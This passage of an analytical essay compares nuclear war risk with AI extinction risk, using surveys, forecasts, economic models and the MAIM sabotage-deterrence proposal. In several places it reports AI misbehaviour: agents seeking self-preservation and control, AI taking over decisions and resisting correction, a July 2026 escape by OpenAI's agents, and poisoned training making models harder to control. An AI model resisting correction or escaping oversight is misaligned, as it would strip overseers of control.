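The two figures also differ in kind, because airlines have a long accident record, whereas the risk from AI is a forecast of something that has never happened. The forecasts concern the rest of the century and AI is not killing 1,600 people a day, so Noetel's word "currently" is wrong. Even so, the figures differ by a factor of 1,400, so if the forecasts are even roughly right, the risk is far above the standard that nearly all of these Australians said they wanted.

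Pollsters could ask similar questions about nuclear weapons, such as how large a yearly risk of nuclear war is worth taking to keep the peace between great powers. These questions would test the yardstick view much better than asking whether people feel safe.

### Nuclear war and AI in the same survey

A few surveys have asked the same people about both dangers at once, which makes the comparison fairer. YouGov did so in the United States in April 2023 and August 2025. In Britain, Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 people to name, without prompts, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. They compare their results with a 2023 YouGov survey in which people picked up to three causes from a list.

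| Survey | What people did | Nuclear weapons or war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, April 2023 | Said they were concerned it would end humanity | 66% | 46% |
| US, April 2023 | Said it was at least somewhat likely to end humanity | 70% | 44% |
| Britain, 2023 | Picked it from a list | 55% | 17% |
| Britain, summer 2024 | Named it without a list | 42% | 9% |
| US, August 2025 | Picked it from a list | 55% | 16% |

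People put nuclear weapons well ahead every time. The size of the gap depends on the method. Someone who rates each danger separately can worry about both, but a limit of three answers forces a ranking, and AI then loses to climate change and pandemics as well. Without a list, AI drops further. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people don't think of AI until somebody mentions it, or that they do think of it and worry about looking silly. (Their nuclear category also includes other weapons of mass destruction.)

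People could probably live with the risk from AI, since they already live with nuclear risk, which they fear more. An advocate of the yardstick view could make this argument, but it is only a prediction about what people would tolerate and doesn't give anyone permission to impose the risk on them. All of these surveys also predate the events of 2026, and the gap between the two fears may be narrower now.

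### How far to trust the answers

YouGov first asked Americans about AI and extinction in early April 2023, right after questions about machines overtaking human intelligence and the "profound risks" in the open letter. Of the 20,810 people asked, 46% were concerned. Critics thought the earlier questions had biased the answers. A week later, YouGov asked a new sample of 1,000 people, with those questions removed or moved to the end, and let them answer that extinction by AI was impossible. Again, 46% were concerned. YouGov also tried three versions of a question about a six-month pause, one with arguments on both sides, and support stayed between 57% and 61%.

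The broad direction of opinion therefore seems fairly reliable, but the exact percentages are not. Before mentioning any particular cause, YouGov asked the same 1,000 people whether they were concerned about the end of the human race, and 43% said yes. Minutes later, 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a broader category that includes it. In a separate survey, YouGov found only 41% concerned that "a technology" would end humanity, although nuclear weapons are a technology. A quarter of the 2023 sample also thought an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, which suggests that some people say yes to almost anything on such a list.

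A comment in an online forum discussion, *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, points out that the word "concerned" makes YouGov's question ambiguous. People might answer according to how probable they think extinction is, or according to how terrible it would be. In the second case, a person who put the chance at one in a million could truthfully say they were very concerned.

Asking for a number does not solve the problem, because most people have little practice with small probabilities. Elsey and Moss cite an earlier American survey by their organisation, Rethink Priorities, about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Some respondents may have used 1% to mean "hardly any chance" and could as easily have written 0.1%. SARA's respondents may likewise have heard "5%" and "0.5%" as "a risk" and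 "a smaller risk", so their answers are better evidence that they would wait for safety than of how much added safety would justify a ten-year wait.

People can also give an opinion in a poll without having to act on it. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that, in a mid-2026 survey of 3,008 registered voters, a quarter thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but did not name it among their top two issues. Defenders of revealed preference can reasonably ask why anyone should believe what such voters say over what they do.

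But people also do nothing when they think they can't change the outcome. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the reckless development of AI, found that a majority of American adults expected companies to build superhuman AI. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that it was safe. The institute's aims may have influenced its questions, but YouGov found a similar pattern with nuclear weapons. Nearly half the public expects a war, and most people wish the weapons did not exist.

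## How large the two risks are and what benefits could justify them

Using nuclear risk as a yardstick for AI requires an estimate of how large that risk is. Researchers have made many estimates for nuclear war and, more recently, for AI. The estimates differ by factors of ten or more, partly because they cover different events. Some are for any nuclear war, some for a war that kills millions, and some for the end of humanity.

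### Working from the Cuban missile crisis

In *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012), a handout for his Stanford students, Martin Hellman explains the numbers he gave to the four steps in his 2008 analysis. To keep the job manageable, he considered only crises over Cuba. He counted three events in 50 years that could have set one off: the American deployment of missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade the island again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. That makes 6% a year. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis, so he multiplied by a third. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and gave the same range for the chance that first use grows into full-scale war:

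0.06 × ⅓ × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005.

The estimated annual probability is therefore between 0.02% and 0.5%. Hellman calls this a lower bound because a nuclear war could start over places other than Cuba.

The last two factors are judgements. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about one in a hundred. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because nobody in Washington knew at the time about the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines or the battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. That is a fair reason to use a figure above one in a hundred, but it doesn't establish how much higher the figure should be.

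Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, later raised his estimate to about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. He ruled out 10% as too high because the world had gone 66 years without a nuclear war since both superpowers built up large arsenals in the mid-1950s. He ruled out 0.1% as too low because it would mean present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. If a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis happened every 66 years, there would be 15 in that time, and he expected at least one to end in war.

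His lower limit depends on how close the world came to war in October 1962. If each crisis has a one-in-three chance of ending in war, getting through 15 in a row without a war is very unlikely. If Bundy's estimate of one in a hundred is right, the chance that any of the 15 ends in war is only 14%. With one such crisis every 66 years, the annual probability of war would then be about 0.015%, compared with 0.5% to 0.8% on Kennedy's odds.

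Hellman defends the use of near misses with the example of Concorde. Before July 2000 no Concorde had crashed, so by its record it was the safest airliner. But its tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of slower jets, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. An analyst could have seen the danger before a burst tyre led to a fire and a fatal crash. The reasoning is sound, but Concorde's tyres burst often enough for engineers to calculate a rate, whereas there has been only one Cuban missile crisis.

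### Asking experts and forecasters

Another method is to ask experts, as Williams, Karger and colleagues did in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). They asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median specialist said 5%, the median superforecaster said 1%, and a sample of the American public said 10%. The median participant spent nine hours on the study's two surveys.

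Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys. In one from 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. Laypeople with an interest in current affairs gave nearly the same figure, 30%. In 2005, 79 security experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%. No attack occurred in that period, which was the likely outcome even if their estimate was right.

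In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which teams of experts and superforecasters debated before giving final estimates. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Experts and superforecasters were much further apart on extinction than on catastrophe, probably because they disagreed about nuclear winter. They also struggled to choose a starting rate. Some used Hiroshima and Nagasaki as the historical rate and others started from zero, and one team noted that this choice alone could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

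Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite Toby Ord's estimates that the next century carries about a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe caused by such a war. They also cite Metaculus, a public forecasting website.

| Outcome | Who estimated it | Estimate | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
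| Nuclear attack | 79 experts, 2005 | 20% in ten years | 2.2% |
| Use in combat | 11 experts, 1997 | 29% by 2047 | 0.7% |
| Major nuclear war | Hellman | – | about 1% |
| War between nuclear powers | Metaculus users, 2025 | 11% before 2070 | 0.26% |
| Full-scale war | Ord | 5% in a century | 0.05% |
| At least 10 million deaths | Specialists, 2024 | 5% before 2045 | 0.26% |
| At least 10 million deaths | Superforecasters, 2024 | 1% before 2045 | 0.05% |
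| Over a tenth of humanity killed | Experts, 2022 | 8% by 2100 | 0.11% |
| Over a tenth of humanity killed | Superforecasters, 2022 | 4% by 2100 | 0.05% |
| Extinction | Experts, 2022 | 0.55% by 2100 | 0.007% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.074% by 2100 | 0.001% |
| Existential catastrophe | Ord | 0.1% in a century | 0.001% |

Most estimates of the chance of nuclear war lie between 0.05% and 2% a year, and estimates of the chance that it causes extinction are far lower. Ord's figures for the two differ by a factor of fifty. Anyone who compares "1% a year" for nuclear war with "5%" for extinction by AI is therefore comparing events of very different severity. Scouras, in *Reflections*, examines case studies, expert judgement, risk assessment and complex systems theory, and concludes that no single method is enough to establish the likelihood of nuclear use.

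### How much 81 years of survival rule out

If nuclear war has the same probability *p* every year, the chance of going 81 years without one, as the world has, is (1 − *p*)⁸¹. The table gives that chance for several values of *p*, along with the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next century.

| Annual probability | Chance of 81 years without war | Chance of war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
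| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.02% | almost 100% |

The record practically rules out an annual risk of 10% and makes 3% look doubtful, but it can barely separate 1% from 0.1%. Someone who thought 1% and 0.1% equally likely in 1945 should, after eighty-one peaceful years, favour 0.1% by only about two to one. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament used a shortcut called the rule of three. If something hasn't happened in *n* tries, its probability per try is probably below 3/*n*, which here gives a ceiling of 3.7% a year.

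The sum also gives every year the same risk, which is clearly wrong. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis carried more than 10% of the total risk over the 66 years he studied. If he is right, we can learn little from long quiet periods about how the next severe crisis will end.

When advocates of the yardstick view say that people have lived with "the nuclear risk" for 81 years, they could therefore mean a 10% chance of war per century or a 63% chance. Putting up with a 10% chance is very different from putting up with a 63% chance, and whether people agreed to either is a separate question.

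### Only survivors can consult the record

Another problem with judging the risk from our survival is that only survivors can make the judgement. If 1,000 copies of the world in 1945 each had a 3% annual chance of a war that kills everyone, about 85 would be left after 81 years. If the annual chance were 0.1%, about 922 would be left. Historians in every surviving world would find no such war in their past, whether the danger had been large or small.

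Some people conclude that a record without disasters is no evidence about risks of this kind. Others answer that our survival is evidence of safety, because survival is more probable in a safe world than in a dangerous one. The philosopher John Leslie gave the example of a prisoner who faces a large firing squad and survives because every shot misses. The prisoner could tell himself that he would not be alive to wonder about it otherwise, but he would do better to suspect that the marksmen never meant to hit him. Philosophers still disagree about which reasoning is right.

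The dispute matters less for nuclear war than it first appears, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. On Ord's figures, 49 out of 50 full-scale wars would not be existential catastrophes. Survivors would know that such a war had happened, so its absence from the record is evidence against a high annual probability. The problem is much worse for extinction, whether by nuclear winter or by AI, because nobody would be left to observe it. Near misses are useful evidence here because people survive to observe them.

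### Estimates for AI

There is no historical record from which to calculate the risk from AI, so estimates rest almost entirely on judgement. The most cited is the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which is now dated. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that AI has advanced a great deal since then and that the survey used several differently worded versions of the question.

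The fairest comparison with nuclear weapons comes from the 2022 tournament, where organisers asked about both dangers using the same definitions. It ended a month before ChatGPT came out. Superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, half their figure for nuclear weapons. AI specialists gave AI a 12% chance, and nuclear specialists gave nuclear weapons 8%. Even the superforecasters thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists their estimate for AI as 0.38%, about five times their estimate for nuclear weapons.

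More recent estimates are mostly higher, though they come from different people. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 Metaculus users gave a mean 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. They warn that in any forecasting contest, a forecaster loses nothing by betting on survival, since points won't matter if everybody dies. They also record estimates of about 10% to 25% from the company heads Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, and about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton.

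People's estimates can change quickly. At the Harvard event in March 2026, an audience heard Nate Soares speak for 13 minutes and then answer a moderator's questions and objections for about 35. The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject before the event, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. The audience was small, but estimates that shift this much after less than an hour of discussion are a weak basis for a benchmark.

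Experts disagree about AI risk partly because they imagine different kinds of AI. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two clusters of belief. One group saw future AI as a controllable tool that people could switch off if it misbehaved, while the other expected an agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with safety research, and only 21% of the whole sample had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek power. Unfamiliarity may explain some of their lack of concern, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied.

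Growiec and Prettner show how modest differences multiply. They divide the path to disaster into the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (*p*₁), the chance that it takes over the main decisions (*p*₂), the chance that its goals are wrong from the start (*p*₃), and the chance that it starts well but later goes wrong and can't be corrected (*p*₄). The total is

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

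Someone who gives each of these four even odds arrives at an estimate of 19%. Keeping AI's arrival at even odds but lowering the other three to 1% each reduces the estimate to 0.01%. As far as Growiec and Prettner know, nobody has asked experts for the four probabilities separately. Doing so would show where the experts disagree.

### A yearly hazard and a single gamble

The risk of nuclear war recurs every year for as long as the weapons exist. At Hellman's figure of 1% a year, the chance of at least one war in a century is 63%. A company that launches one decisive AI system with a 5% chance of disaster takes that risk once. This is about the same risk as five years at Hellman's figure. Spread over a century, it is about 0.05% a year, a twentieth of his figure.

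Hellman's 1% is the chance of a nuclear war, while the 5% is the chance of extinction or something close to it, so this sum doesn't show that AI is the smaller danger. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century, and 5% is fifty times that.

Another difference is that people can reduce a yearly risk while they live with it, but have to do all the safety work for a single gamble before the launch. If governments ran a 1% annual risk of nuclear war for ten years and then cut it to 0.1%, the total risk over the century would be 17%, compared with 63% if the annual risk stayed at 1%.

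Whether AI is a single gamble depends on what goes wrong. Launching a system that could overpower its makers would be a single gamble, because failure would be final. Success might also end the danger, and Growiec and Prettner assume that an AI that shared people's goals and stayed correctable would pose no further risk to them. Misuse is a lasting hazard, since anyone who has saved a copy of a dangerous open-weight model can use it in any later year. Other lasting hazards are a system that behaves well at first and goes wrong decades later, and one whose side effects build up slowly as the economy grows.

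For now, companies release one model after another, and several of them are competing. If ten successive systems each carried a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40%. This series of releases looks more like the repeated risk of the nuclear case than the single launch that many arguments assume. It also leaves opportunities to stop between launches, until a system is powerful enough to make the outcome permanent.

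### What each risk would have to buy

Counting lives gives a rough estimate of the benefit each technology would need to deliver. Shulman and Thornley assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people, mostly through famine, though some scientists doubt that the climate effects would be so severe. Ord's annual risk of 0.05% would then mean 2.5 million expected deaths a year. The Second World War killed about 80 million people, so nuclear deterrence would offset those expected deaths if it prevented a war of that size every 32 years. That is roughly the pace of 1914 to 1945, and a believer in deterrence could defend it. If the risk is Hellman's 1% a year, deterrence would have to prevent a Second World War every 19 months, which is implausible.

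Whether nuclear weapons are worth their risk depends on which estimate is right, and we can't determine that from the historical record. A lower death toll would strengthen the case for deterrence, though the existence of other options, such as keeping far fewer warheads, would weaken it.

By the same calculation, a 5% chance that AI kills 8 billion people means 400 million expected deaths. About 62 million people die every year, and a very optimistic assumption is that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths. If six years of safety work could remove the risk, about 370 million people would die during the wait, compared with 400 million expected deaths from launching at once. Waiting would be better even without counting future generations, and the case for it is much stronger if superintelligence would prevent only some deaths. On the same assumptions, a delay that only halved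 the risk would have to take less than about three years to be worthwhile.

### Trading growth against extinction

Economists have tried to work out how much risk faster growth could justify. Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who decides for all of humanity between two futures. In the one without an AI takeover, consumption grows at 1.75% a year and AI poses no existential risk. In the other, there is a probability *p* that everyone dies at once. If they survive, an AI that serves human interests runs the economy and consumption grows at 30% a year for ever. The planner adds up the well-being in each future, giving later years less weight at a rate of 3% a year. The highest acceptable risk is the *p* at which the two futures are equally good:

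(1 − *p*) × well-being with AI = well-being without AI.

The answer depends mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people consume more. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

At a value of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so endless growth adds well-being without limit and can outweigh a large chance of death. Above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so people who are already comfortable would gain little from being a thousand times richer and have a great deal to lose. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which fits most studies of how individuals behave. At that value, the speed of growth hardly matters. Raising it from 30% to 40% a year moves the limit on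 acceptable risk only from 0.28% to 0.30%.

The figure of 0.28% also depends heavily on a less visible assumption about how much people consume relative to the minimum needed to stay alive. The model's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With risk aversion of 1.5, this puts present life at 99.5% of the ceiling, so the planner will risk almost nothing to gain the last half a percent. If people consumed 100 times the minimum instead, which still seems generous for the world as a whole, they would be at 90% of the ceiling, and the same formula would allow a risk of about 6%. Someone who believes the 5% from the 2023 survey would therefore reject the gamble under the first assumption and take it under the second.

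The planner is also much stricter about dangers that continue after the launch. Under the preferred settings, the planner would accept an AI that was certain to cause extinction only if extinction came at least 196 years later. If the yearly risk kept rising with consumption, the planner would never accept the AI.

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, built earlier models of AI as a one-off choice between growth and existential risk. As Growiec and Prettner describe them, his results depend on the same ceiling. The gains from growth can outweigh a real chance of extinction if there is no ceiling, but with one, life becomes more valuable as people get richer while extra consumption matters less and less. Jones also considered the possibility that AI might cure diseases and lower death rates. This makes the gamble more attractive at any level of risk aversion, because extra years of life don't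 lose their value the way extra consumption does. Bostrom's very high break-even figures also come from longer life rather than wealth. The strongest economic case for taking a large risk with AI is therefore medical, and it weakens if narrower systems could deliver the same cures.

These planners are hypothetical. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders or company heads, whose careers suggest an unusual appetite for risk, will probably make the decision. Under this model, a company head who estimates the danger at 25% and has a risk aversion of 1 would go ahead. If most of the people he was deciding for have a risk aversion nearer 1.5, they would consider that risk about 90 times too high.

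### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis would spend

Shulman and Thornley avoid most of these difficulties by asking how much a government should pay to make catastrophe less likely. They use the method that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, or what extra wages they demand for small increases. The Department of Transportation uses this method to derive a value of $11.8 million for each life saved, with a low estimate of about $7 million.

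They then combine Ord's estimates of the risk over a century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The chance of at least one such catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%, which is equivalent to 1.85% per decade. They propose measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that these would reduce the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. They define a catastrophe as killing at least five people in nine, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, this benefit is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years, which is still well above the cost. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

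The calculation excludes future generations and foreigners, and about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. Its weak point is the assumption that the package would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley support only by saying that it seems a low bar. On their cautious figures, the package would cost more than its benefits are worth if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points. More than 90% of the spending they itemise is for preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI.

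That makes the $10 billion for AI easier to justify, because it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by only about one in 65,000. Growiec and Prettner likewise conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety. Even with a risk aversion of 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. That sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing at 30% a year would make up the loss in about seven years.

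Cost-benefit analysis is much less useful for deciding whether to take a 5% risk at all. The value of $11.8 million is based on small risks. A typical worker wants about $1,180 to accept one extra chance in 10,000 of dying, but few would accept $11.8 million to die for certain.

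## Whether nuclear deterrence has a counterpart in AI

Many people put up with nuclear weapons because they believe fear of retaliation keeps anyone from using them. If a similar fear could keep states away from the most dangerous AI projects, people might have a comparable reason to put up with advanced AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a way to create that fear. They call the approach mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

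### What nuclear deterrence relies on

To the extent that nuclear deterrence has worked, it has done so partly because some weapons would survive a first strike. A nuclear state that fell behind in AI would still have its weapons, but *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a rival with superintelligence might find a way around them, for instance with much better missile defences. An analysis from the US Military Academy's Modern War Institute describes how AI could help sensors find submarines from tiny changes in sea temperature. AI would also help to hide submarines, for example by steering drones that imitate real ones. The analysis therefore predicts that the long contest between hiding and finding submarines will speed up, not suddenly end. Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike may continue to deter nuclear attacks, but they won't stop a rival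 from training a more powerful AI system unless a state is willing to start a nuclear war over it.

Deterrence also depends on knowing who attacked, because people who expect to stay anonymous have less reason to fear retaliation. Radar and satellites show where a missile came from, but a cyberattack that spoils a training run may look like an engineering fault. Investigators might also be unable to tell who made a virus designed with an AI system.

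Deterrence also requires that the forbidden act be obvious. Nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion over a city for anything else, and even a secret test leaves traces. After the first Soviet test in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, though some senior officials in Washington still didn't want to believe the result. The Modern War Institute doubts that there will be a comparable way to detect superintelligence. People may take a while to agree that it has arrived.

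Finally, deterrence works only if leaders expect to lose by defying it. A president who launches a nuclear attack on an equally armed country can expect his own to be destroyed, but a leader racing to build superintelligence may expect to win. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that in a winner-takes-all race states will keep going even if catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat as worse.

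AI fits these conditions poorly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that mutual assured destruction has lasted even though its assumptions, such as rational leaders and secure forces, fit reality imperfectly. They say the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on features of AI and that the nuclear parallel is only a teaching aid.

### How MAIM would work

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that if one country were about to build superintelligence alone, other governments would have a strong reason to stop the project. If that country kept control of the system, it could develop weapons that nobody else could match. If it lost control, the system could threaten every country, including the one that built it.

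Rival states would most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. It might turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one. People would also be supervising the work least closely then, so the chance of losing control would be especially high.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses. A state would start by spying on a rival's AI project. It could then move to covert sabotage, in which an insider tampers with training data or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished system performs poorly. The model for this is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. If covert methods failed, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. The next steps are physical strikes on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary,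 and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts stability because sabotaging a rival's AI project would be fairly easy. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A company could fix these weaknesses, but the work would slow it down in the race. Each government therefore knows that a bid for dominance would probably provoke sabotage and fail, and so has less reason to make one. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position, without any agreement between them.

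Hendrycks and Khoja expect that governments will have to work to maintain MAIM. They want governments to tell each other which projects would provoke which response, to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to avoid protecting projects so heavily that rivals panic. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

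### Sabotage beforehand, retaliation afterwards

Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, while under the similarly named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), it threatens to wreck an AI project before the project can do harm.

Sabotage has a clear advantage over nuclear retaliation because it comes early enough that it might stop the project. Retaliation can't bring back a destroyed city, so a nuclear deterrent has already failed if somebody has to use it. This is also why Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can work without attribution. A company that expects somebody to ruin its training run has a reason to be careful, even if it will never find out who did it.

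But prevention relies on much weaker evidence than retaliation does. A state that intends to retaliate can wait for the explosions, as Soviet plans called for in 1983. A government that relied on MAIM would have to attack based on a forecast of what someone else's computers would produce, because once a superintelligence appeared, the government might be unable to respond.

MAIM would probably also involve more frequent attacks than nuclear deterrence. No state has ever carried out the threat behind mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that governments could use early, limited sabotage to send a message if they fail to understand each other by other means. People who tolerate nuclear deterrence are living with a threat that leaders hope never to carry out, whereas under MAIM they might have to tolerate repeated attacks between nuclear-armed states.

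MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that it needs AI projects to stay exposed to attack, whereas nuclear powers protect their weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if companies learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, a situation it calls dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Later events have weakened that comparison. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it negotiate away the programme had not succeeded by November 2026. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike the United States and China.

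The American nuclear monopoly lasted roughly four years, as Hendrycks and Schmidt recall in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb project in those years, although it had reason to fear the result. Nuclear deterrence between the two countries developed only after both had the weapon. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would have to work earlier, before anybody had superintelligence, and at the comparable stage nuclear threats did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

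### Unclear triggers and hidden projects

Critics complain that MAIM has no clear trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help, is a usable red line, and that rivals would be justified in disrupting one. But automation is a matter of degree. A company might let AI run nearly all of its experiments while a few employees still approve each one, and two governments could easily disagree about whether that counts. The question is no longer remote, since technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research.

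Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work even when the threshold for retaliation is vague. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since a foreign government would gain little from blacking out America in peacetime. An AI company gains something from every advance towards the threshold, so it has much more reason to find out exactly where the threshold is.

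A trigger is harder to choose if AI advances quickly. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis says the proposal's key assumption is that AI reaches some stage at which rivals can both detect the danger and interrupt it in time. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier AI.) He thinks recursive self-improvement might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if necessary. An earlier line would give more warning, but it would also cover more ordinary research, and governments would be less willing to respect it.

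Even a clear line is useless if nobody can tell when a rival has crossed it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations with a model that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors. At least a dozen American companies were working on frontier models when Arnold wrote, some at several sites. A government might also spread false information to make its projects look less advanced.

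Mistaking an ordinary project for a superintelligence project, or missing a real one, could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages what it believes is a superintelligence project, but China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. In the opposite case, American spies overlook a new kind of model and China gets superintelligence first. OpenAI took days to notice its own agents' escape in July 2026, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know even less about what a company's systems were doing.

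Governments that can't see clearly how close their rivals are to superintelligence face pressure to strike early. If a government expects to be attacked once it looks close, it may attack the rival's project first. The rival can reason the same way, which makes both more nervous. Espionage makes this worse because a spy who is checking on a project can also steal from it, and the other side can't easily tell which the spy intended.

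Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right. Intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI companies regardless, and talks about red lines might prevent some misunderstandings. But telling governments to prepare for sabotage could also make them quicker to use it. Nuclear powers reduced a similar pressure by putting missiles on submarines, which made it safer for leaders to wait, but MAIM has no comparable safeguard.

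### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), analysts at the RAND Corporation, raise a more basic objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They doubt that a government would give up a project merely because somebody might destroy it. The government would be about as badly off if it abandoned the project as if the project were destroyed, so it may as well try.

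Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a determined racer. The racer would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least learn its intentions. These are real benefits, but they would slow the race without stopping it.

Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and his co-author Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Governments have less reason to risk a war over a lead that isn't decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a recursion could turn those months into an enormous gap. Nuclear history can't settle this disagreement because it is about a forecast.

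Sabotage might also create the danger it is supposed to prevent. The Modern War Institute warns that an enemy who feeds false data to an advanced AI system could damage whatever constrains its behaviour. The institute is mainly concerned with systems connected to nuclear forces, and suggests that states might declare some kinds of tampering off limits. The worry seems just as relevant to MAIM's covert stage, because hackers who poison a training run to make a model less capable might also make it harder to control.

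### Resilience and restraint

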